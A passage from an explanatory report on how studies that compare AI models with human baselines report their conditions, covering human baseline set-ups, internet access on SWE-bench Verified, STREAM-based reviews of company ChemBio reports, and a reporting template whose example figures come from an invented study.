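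### How far published work complies

Reporting has remained uneven since the critical review by Wei and colleagues, as two baselines from 2026 show. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, describes its closed human condition clearly. The 36 participants were 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 IT engineers, who were expected to take at most about five hours. They could use pen and paper, calculators and translation software, but not search engines, chatbots or any other outside help.

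*Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without first reasoning in writing, reports 733 human attempts, of which 495 succeeded. It does not give the number of people who made them. The data came from two sources with no common way to identify participants, and some of the 31 participation records may belong to the same person. Without a count of people, readers can't tell how far the results depend on a few individuals.

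Benchmark documentation can omit whether models should have internet access. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred set-up, so CAISI discovered the difference from transcripts that the other evaluators had published. CAISI now recommends that benchmark developers state whether models should have access.

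The most systematic evidence on company reports comes from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), which applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met fully or in part by at least one company. No company met the other seven, which include a full description of the prompts, tools and other methods used to draw out the model's abilities. For most individual tests, the reporting met far fewer criteria than the combined total. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

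Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, the model outperformed experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. But on a virology test, the experts had answered a harder version that required them to find every correct answer, while the model had to choose only one. Adding human scores from other publications makes a model's score easier to understand, but it can also introduce a difference in conditions that readers will miss unless someone points it out.

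Three reports from one spring are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has since become more detailed. Their findings are also about biology and chemistry. For research benchmarks, the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that available resources and repeated attempts affect results and recommends stating the conditions under which a result applies.

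### A short reporting template

This template adds lookups and reading time to what the STREAM standard requires. The example entries use scores and lookup rates from the invented study above. The intervals assume the same standard deviation of 0.25.

| Item | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 47 in each condition, randomly assigned; software engineers from professional networks | 123 runs in each condition, randomly assigned; named model and scaffold |
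| Earlier exposure | No participant had seen the tasks | Tasks published after the model's training cutoff |
| Open condition | Frozen web copy, with its date; shared search tool | Same |
| Closed condition | Supplied files only; no phones | Supplied files only; no network |
| Software packages | Same set in both conditions | Same |
| AI tools | None | None apart from the agent itself |
| Time budget | 8 hours, stated in advance; reading counts | Same |
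| Incentives | Hourly pay and a bonus for high scores | Not applicable |
| Reading, open and closed | Median minutes in each condition | Median amount of text in each condition |
| Runs with an online lookup | 95% open, 15% closed | 10% open, 0% closed |
| Enforcement | Traffic logs and screen recordings; number of exclusions and reasons | Traffic logs and transcript review; number of exclusions and reasons |
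| Mean score | 0.50 open, 0.30 closed | 0.48 open, 0.45 closed |
| Access effect (95% interval) | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.30) | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |

| Comparison | Agent minus human (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Both closed | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |
| Both open | −0.02 (−0.10 to 0.06) |
| Interaction | −0.17 (−0.29 to −0.05) |
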